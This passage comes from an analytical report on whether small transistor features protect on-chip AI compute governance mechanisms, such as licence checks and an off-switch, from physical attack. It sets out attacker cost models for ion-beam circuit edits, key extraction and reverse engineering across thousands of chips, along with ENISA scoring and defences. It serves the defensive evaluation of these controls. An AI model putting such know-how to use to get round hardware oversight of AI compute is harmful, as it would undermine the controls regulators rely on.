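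A better physical argument is that gallium ions damage the area around the cut, but operators have reduced this damage on 7 nm chips by using lower energies. The known limits therefore apply to particular beams at particular energies, and none rules out editing in general.

Among the published proposals, Petrie's comes closest to claiming that small features make an attack impossible. But Petrie refers only to "most common" tools and adds five other defences, which would be unnecessary if nobody could edit the chip.

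### Whether small features slow an attacker down

O'Gara and colleagues claim only that small features, extra metal layers and advanced packaging can make a security circuit harder to find. This is compatible with their warning that failure-analysis methods help attackers, because an attack can be possible and still take longer. The works they cite for the claim are evidence that features are shrinking and the number of layers is growing, but none of them measures how much longer an attack takes as a result.

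The same complexity also hinders defenders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it makes Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip, harder to find. That also affects Petrie's plan, which relies on auditors taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to check for tampering with the design.

Delaying attackers is more useful if chips don't stay in use for long. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years, or that owners upgrade every two years. If attackers took two years to develop a method for a chip that lasts three, they would have one year to use it. If the manufacturer fixed the weakness in the next generation, the attackers would have to start again, though they would keep their equipment and experience.

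An attacker may not need long to find the blocks in Petrie's design. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so a block of 40,000 transistors would be about 20 µm wide. That is over 100 times the width of the laser spot that Ravikumar and colleagues used on a 7 nm chip. An attacker who recognised one block could search for copies of the same pattern. Petrie suggests using several different layouts, which would make this search harder.

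Rambus makes the main counterargument, that an adversary will have the same leading-edge failure-analysis equipment that a chipmaker needs. Chipmakers have such equipment, since they can find faults even in their 2 nm chips, but the conclusion holds only for some attackers. Rambus has in mind national laboratories and other state-funded groups, which could probably obtain the newest tools. A smaller group might not be able to, and even a state may lack the design files that make the tools so effective for the chip's maker.

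Rambus does not include small features among the countermeasures it recommends, which is telling even though the company sells security products. It suggests countering laser probing by splitting data into random parts that cross the chip at different times, or by putting metal on the back of the chip. It also suggests using look-alike gates, which perform a different operation from the one they appear to perform, so that an attacker who reverse engineers the chip gets the wrong circuit diagram. Rambus expects these gates to delay an attacker greatly.

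To counter ion-beam edits, its researchers are working on a chip that derives part of its secret key from a fingerprint of its metal wiring, so that any edit would corrupt the key. This wouldn't directly help Petrie's main design, which has no secret key.

Semiconductor Engineering's *New Security Risks Create Need For Stealthy Chips* argues that chips become more vulnerable with each new process, because thinner materials let out more light and other radiation and because attackers have better equipment. Mike Borza of the chip-design software company Synopsys describes reading keys from the light that a thinned chip emits. His example is weak evidence about the newest chips, whose light is harder to detect and may be blocked by backside power wiring. The article's point about equipment, which O'Gara and colleagues also make, is stronger.

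### Repeating the attack on thousands of chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that physical attacks are possible but too costly to repeat. It rates 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Weak firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
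| Well-funded groups outside government | Power measurements and voltage glitches on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Circuit edit, probing, full reverse engineering | The attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari accepts that a state could edit or probe a chip, but calls it "economically implausible" to do this to thousands of chips one by one. A state would more likely tamper with the design, the packaging or the foundry's work, because a hidden weakness added there would reach every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore doesn't ask for tamper-proof chips. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but may detect it.

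This argument doesn't depend on feature size, since it would apply equally to chips with large transistors if each chip needed hours of skilled work. Ansari also gives no estimate of the cost. EAG Laboratories already advertises that it can produce hundreds of edited samples of a chip for customers' demonstrations and tests. If a governed chip had a single licence check that one cut could disable, an attacker might well manage to edit thousands of chips. Ansari's conclusion is much more likely to hold if every chip has thousands of blocks.

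Petrie relies on the same reasoning. The off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a handful doesn't defeat it. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project outside government that has a budget of about $1 billion, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. Ansari lists circuit edit only under state attackers, which may be too optimistic, because a project with that much money could rent ion-beam machines and hire people to run them.

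Ansari also doubts some details of Petrie's design. Judging by smartcards and payment terminals, 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against power measurements and voltage glitches. The blocks would also be exposed across the chip, without a single protective boundary around them. There seems to be room for larger blocks, since doubling their size would still use only about 1 per cent of an H100. Nobody has yet manufactured the design or tested it against a physical attack.

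### Designs that put the protection elsewhere

Other proposals rely less on the chip itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks that its owner follows agreed rules. The processor could be a separate device or part of the AI chip. The report describes putting it on the AI chip's die as especially promising, partly because it is harder to tamper with there. The report still calls for a secure enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip, because otherwise an adversary could modify the hardware.

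It is uncertain whether a good enough enclosure exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that current protections against tampering may be insufficient for high-stakes international agreements, and that countries may have to develop new protections together. Physical defences are also harder to verify mathematically than software or a chip's logic.

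*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more sceptical about on-chip mechanisms in general. It predicts that, without a major effort by governments and companies, these mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. That effort might include replacing millions of AI chips. Better security might also delay the whole chip, which gives its maker a commercial reason to resist. The report suggests doing the verification in separate hardware, so that engineers can design each device for a single purpose. An attacker would then target the separate device, its enclosure or its connection to the AI chip, and the AI chip's small transistors would offer little protection.

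## From one opened chip to thousands: what small features do change

A chipmaker that can debug its newest process has proved that its tools can reach the circuits. The owner of 10,000 locked AI chips would have a harder job unlocking them, because that owner lacks most of the information that guides the chipmaker's engineers and may have to repeat the work on every chip. Small features make the job harder still, but how much harder depends mainly on how many changes each chip needs and whether all the chips contain the same secret.

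### What the chipmaker knows and the attacker doesn't

An attacker has only some of the advantages that a chipmaker's engineers have. The engineers have the layout files, which show what lies under any point on the die, and they know the thickness and material of each layer. They can also switch on test modes, load values they have chosen, and compare a faulty chip with a good one.

| Resource | Chipmaker's engineer | Owner of thousands of chips | Outsider with one chip |
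|---|---|---|---|
| Layout files | Yes | No | No |
| Test modes | Open | Usually locked | Usually locked |
| Chips with known keys | Yes | Only if buyers can set the keys | No |
| Good chips for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spare chips to ruin | Many | Many | None |
| Process knowledge | Full | Little | Little |

A data-centre owner therefore has enough chips but too little information. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also treats information as the scarcer resource. Its method for rating attacks on smartcards gives points for everything an attacker needs, so a higher total means a more secure product, and 31 points put a product in the top class. An attack adds 5 points if working it out takes a machine that costs more than €200,000, such as a high-end focused ion beam, and 9 if it takes design information that only a few individuals can see. ENISA reasons that such information sits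 in huge databases that only special tools can interpret, so colleagues would probably notice even an insider trying to steal it.

Special test chips can add another 9 points. These "open samples" run any test software, or have some protections switched off, so an evaluator can look for weak spots without destroying the chip. ENISA warns that a similar product with fewer protections may serve an attacker just as well. A chipmaker that sold the same AI processor with and without governance functions might give attackers such a product.

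Attackers can often manage without inside help. According to *Tamper Resistance*, almost none of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and most began with a card bought in a shop. Laboratories in China were charging about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a circuit, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip with 100,000 gates. At that price, and with four transistors to a gate, reconstructing all 80 billion transistors of an H100 would cost $6 billion. Reconstructing one of the small security blocks in James Petrie's off-switch design, with about 10,000 gates, would cost $3,000. Laboratories would probably charge more per gate for a 5 nm chip, but an attacker who can find the right circuit doesn't need the layout of the whole chip.

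### When one success is enough

An attacker can afford many failures if a single success pays for them all. Suppose that each attempt to read a key succeeds with probability q, and that every failure ruins the chip. The chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting the key from each chip, 59 chips give a 95 per cent chance of getting it. If smaller features cut the chance per chip to 1 per cent, the attacker needs 299 chips. These success rates are only illustrative, but an owner of 10,000 chips could spare the extra 240. ENISA adds just 3 points to an attack's difficulty rating when working out the attack uses up more than 100 chips. For a mass-produced device, it doesn't call the attack impractical until the number reaches 2,000.

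When every device holds the same secret, an attacker needs to break only one. Pay-TV cards often shared a secret, so a pirate who broke one card could make any number of copies, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can steal from only one account. Broadcasters responded by giving each card several keys or algorithms and switching to unused ones when pirate cards appeared. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the pirates' customers then lost service until somebody repeated the attack.

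ENISA separately scores the work of developing an attack and of repeating it on another device. The next table applies its scales to a hypothetical attack that uses a high-end ion beam and no confidential information.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Design information | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
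| Chips used | 10 to 29: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Over €200,000: 5 | Over €200,000: 6 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The total of 30 is one point short of the top class. If the attacker also needed design information that the maker restricts to particular teams, the total would rise to 34. If the attack revealed a master key common to all devices, repeating the attack would add no points, because the instructions for it would already contain the key. The total would then be 16, the lowest score that earns a rating.

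These scales come from a February 2025 draft, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) now lists a final version from December 2025. The method is limited for AI chips because it rates repeating the attack on one more device, not on 10,000.

### Secrets that differ from chip to chip

Chipmakers can give each chip its own key, so that reading one key compromises only one chip. But this helps only if reading a key is slow or expensive. On a 20 nm chip, Lohrke and colleagues reached a rate of less than 15 minutes and about $75 per key. At that rate, reading 10,000 keys would take less than 2,500 hours of machine time and cost about $750,000.

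Their target had unusually large memory cells. Smaller cells would probably make each extraction slower and less reliable. If every chip had a separate key, an attacker would have to repeat that harder extraction 10,000 times, so small features protect separate keys better than a shared one.

Keys may also leak before they reach the chips. *Tamper Resistance* describes how the British intelligence agency GCHQ hacked the systems that the SIM-card maker Gemalto used to load keys, and obtained files containing the keys for millions of cards. Giving each card a different key did not prevent this, because the files held all of them. A chip could instead create its own private key and give the factory only the matching public key. That would take extra time in the factory, and the chip would seem to need a random number generator.

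Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, but the licence provider still holds a private key, and anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip that trusts it. The size of the chip's transistors does not affect how hard it is to steal the key from the provider. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use such keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

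### Repeating an edit on thousands of chips

In computer security the defender usually has to stop every attack, while the attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that a chip with thousands of security blocks reverses this, because the attacker has to get past every block without breaking the chip. The following figures are illustrative. Each edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time and takes one hour, and any failure ruins the chip. The share of chips that survive n edits is then 0.99ⁿ, and the machine time in years is

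chips × edits per chip × hours per edit / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. One tool-year is one machine working day and night for a year.

| Edits per chip | Chips still working | Tool-years for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1,100 |

With one edit per chip, a single machine could unlock almost all of the 10,000 chips in just over a year. With 1,000 edits per chip, 1,100 machines would need a year to work through them, and probably none of the chips would survive.

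Jonathan H of TamperSec, which makes secure enclosures for AI hardware, argued in an online discussion that editing a chip is cheap, estimating less than an hour per edit, about a day of preparation per chip, and $100 to $350 an hour to rent a university's ion-beam machine. TamperSec benefits if customers believe that edits are cheap, and a university's machine may not be good enough for the newest chips. But even at these prices, 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion to $3.5 billion in machine time. That is at least the whole budget of the $1 billion secret project that Petrie is mainly worried about. One edit per chip would cost $1 million to $3.5 million.

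Automation could greatly reduce the time, because the attacker would make the same edits in the same places on every chip. At one minute per edit, 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips would take 19 years of tool time. Almost every chip would still be ruined before its edits were finished, unless the edits also became more reliable.

### How smaller features change the arithmetic

Smaller features can lower the success rate of each edit and make each one take longer. If f is the small chance that an edit ruins the chip, the share of chips that survive n edits is approximately

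exp(−n·f)

If each edit has a probability f of destroying the chip, the fraction of chips that survive n edits is about exp(−n·f). The foundry's yield formula has the same form, exp(−A·D), where A is the die area and D is the defect density. About 37 per cent of chips survive when n·f equals 1, so an attacker who must make 1,000 edits to each chip needs a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 per edit to save a third of the chips.

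Suppose that smaller features double the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent and the time per edit from one hour to two. The next table gives the machine time per working chip, including time spent on ruined chips. It assumes that the attacker tests a chip only after finishing all its edits.

| Edits per chip | 1 hour, 1% failures | 2 hours, 2% failures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 2 times |
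| 10 | 11 hours | 24 hours | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 270 hours | 1,500 hours | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 | 23 million hours | 1.2 trillion hours | 50,000 times |

For a chip with a single licence check, the smaller features add one hour to the attacker's work. Going from one edit to 100 adds about 270 hours, even on the older process. The number of edits therefore matters much more than feature size, though smaller features increase its effect.

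The model is probably too pessimistic for the attacker. Some failed edits would leave a block locked but undamaged, and the operator could try again. Failures would also tend to cluster, since an operator who had lined up the beam well on one chip would do better on all of that chip's edits. Foundries allow for clustered defects with the formula (1 + A·D/α)^(−α). If failed edits clustered as strongly as defects do when α is 3, then after 1,000 edits with a 1 per cent failure rate

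(1 + 10/3)^(−3) ≈ 1.2 per cent

of chips would survive, some 300 times as many as in the simple model. The attacker would still ruin about 80 chips for each one unlocked. With 10,000 edits, the survivors would fall to about 1 in 40,000.

All these figures also hold only if the attacker has to edit every block. If one wire controlled all the blocks, the top row of the table would apply instead.

### Chips age while tools improve

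A chip's dimensions are fixed once it is made, but the tools an attacker can rent keep improving. Petrie's calculations assume that chips with the off-switch stay in service for five years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and then another four years before enough chips had them. By then the first of those chips would be about four years old.

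ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings from time to time because computing power grows, tools become cheaper and easier to get, and new ones appear. Once evaluators consider an attack technique established, they also stop giving points for the effort of inventing it. An unchanged chip can therefore score lower a few years later.

In 2001 Ross Anderson advised the chipmaker Actel on a programmable chip, and the designers built in defences against every attack they knew of. About eight years later, according to *Tamper Resistance*, Sergei Skorobogatov read an encryption key from the faint light the chip emitted, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers.

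Anderson has also revised his judgement of smartcards over three editions of the textbook. In 2001 he thought no technology could keep out a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition, an attack could take a year and cost more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he thought attackers were catching up again, because most security chips had stayed at about 100 nm while makers of test equipment were aiming at 9 nm. Smartcard makers could have moved to a newer process, but an AI chip already in a data centre keeps the same transistors for as long as it runs.

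Extra blocks can offset some of this. If tools improved enough over a chip's life to cut the failure rate per edit to a tenth, starting with ten times as many blocks would keep the protection the same, since n·f would be unchanged.

Chips also lose value as they age, so an attacker gains less from a late success. For smartcards, ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious limit on how long an attack can take and still be useful, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time. That limit may be too short for AI chips if their owner cannot legally buy new ones and so has a reason to keep the old chips running and keep attacking them.

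### Defences that do not depend on size

Redundancy is the cheapest on-chip defence to add. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would cover only about 0.04 cm² of an H100. At 0.1 manufacturing defects per cm², defects in the blocks would spoil about 0.4 per cent of chips.

A tamper response wipes a key or disables the chip when sensors detect an intrusion. O'Gara and colleagues list several possibilities, from deleting a key that the chip needs to start up to igniting a thin layer of reactive particles that destroys the circuits. According to a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, many self-destruct proposals need complex manufacturing, special materials and a lot more research, which limits their practical use. An attacker with many spare chips can also learn from each one that destroys itself.

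False alarms become a problem in large data centres. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 100 years, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about two a week. Cold can also trigger erasure during shipping, because some security modules erase themselves if they freeze, to stop attackers from using low temperatures to preserve the memory. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and according to *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

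Designers can also derive a key from small random variations in a physical structure, such as the enclosure that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Drilling through the enclosure changes its electrical properties, so the chip can no longer compute the key that decrypts its data. The enclosure needs no battery to protect the data while the power is off. Keys derived from variations in the chip's own memory cells are less useful, because they don't protect the rest of the chip against tampering. *Tamper Resistance* adds that some program on the chip has to read such a key, so an attacker can look for it there. Foundries also try to remove the variation the key depends on, and a change in the manufacturing process can suddenly make the key insecure.

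Inspection detects tampering after it has happened. Ansari proposes examining cross-sections of chips and checking registries for inconsistencies. If an owner had altered 10 per cent of a large stock of chips, an inspector examining 29 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The inspector would still have to recognise the alteration, and small features make that harder. One cut wire among billions of transistors is much harder to see than a broken seal on an enclosure.

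### Shielding a circuit from its own maker

Each of these barriers also hinders engineers looking for a fault. A metal layer that blocks an attacker's laser blocks the chipmaker's laser too. An enclosure that wipes the chip when someone opens it may destroy the evidence of why the chip failed. O'Gara and colleagues warn that enclosures could keep AI developers from repairing their own hardware, and that these enclosures would have to release far more heat than those around ordinary security devices.

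Test modes are the clearest example. *Tamper Resistance* describes a typical chip with a self-test routine that lets the factory read and check all the memory. Some makers disable the routine by blowing a fuse, and others protect it with a password, but attackers have defeated both. Removing the routine altogether would make the chip safer from such attacks, but the maker would have more trouble testing new chips and examining those customers send back.

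Chipmakers can ease the conflict by debugging chips before loading any keys or fitting an enclosure, and by testing a security block in an exposed part of a trial chip before copying it thousands of times. They can also keep a few chips with the protections switched off, but these don't help with a fault that appears only in the finished product, and they are the open samples an attacker would want. ENISA gives them the full 9 points only if the maker keeps their number small, guards them in a secure building and never lets one leave the company.
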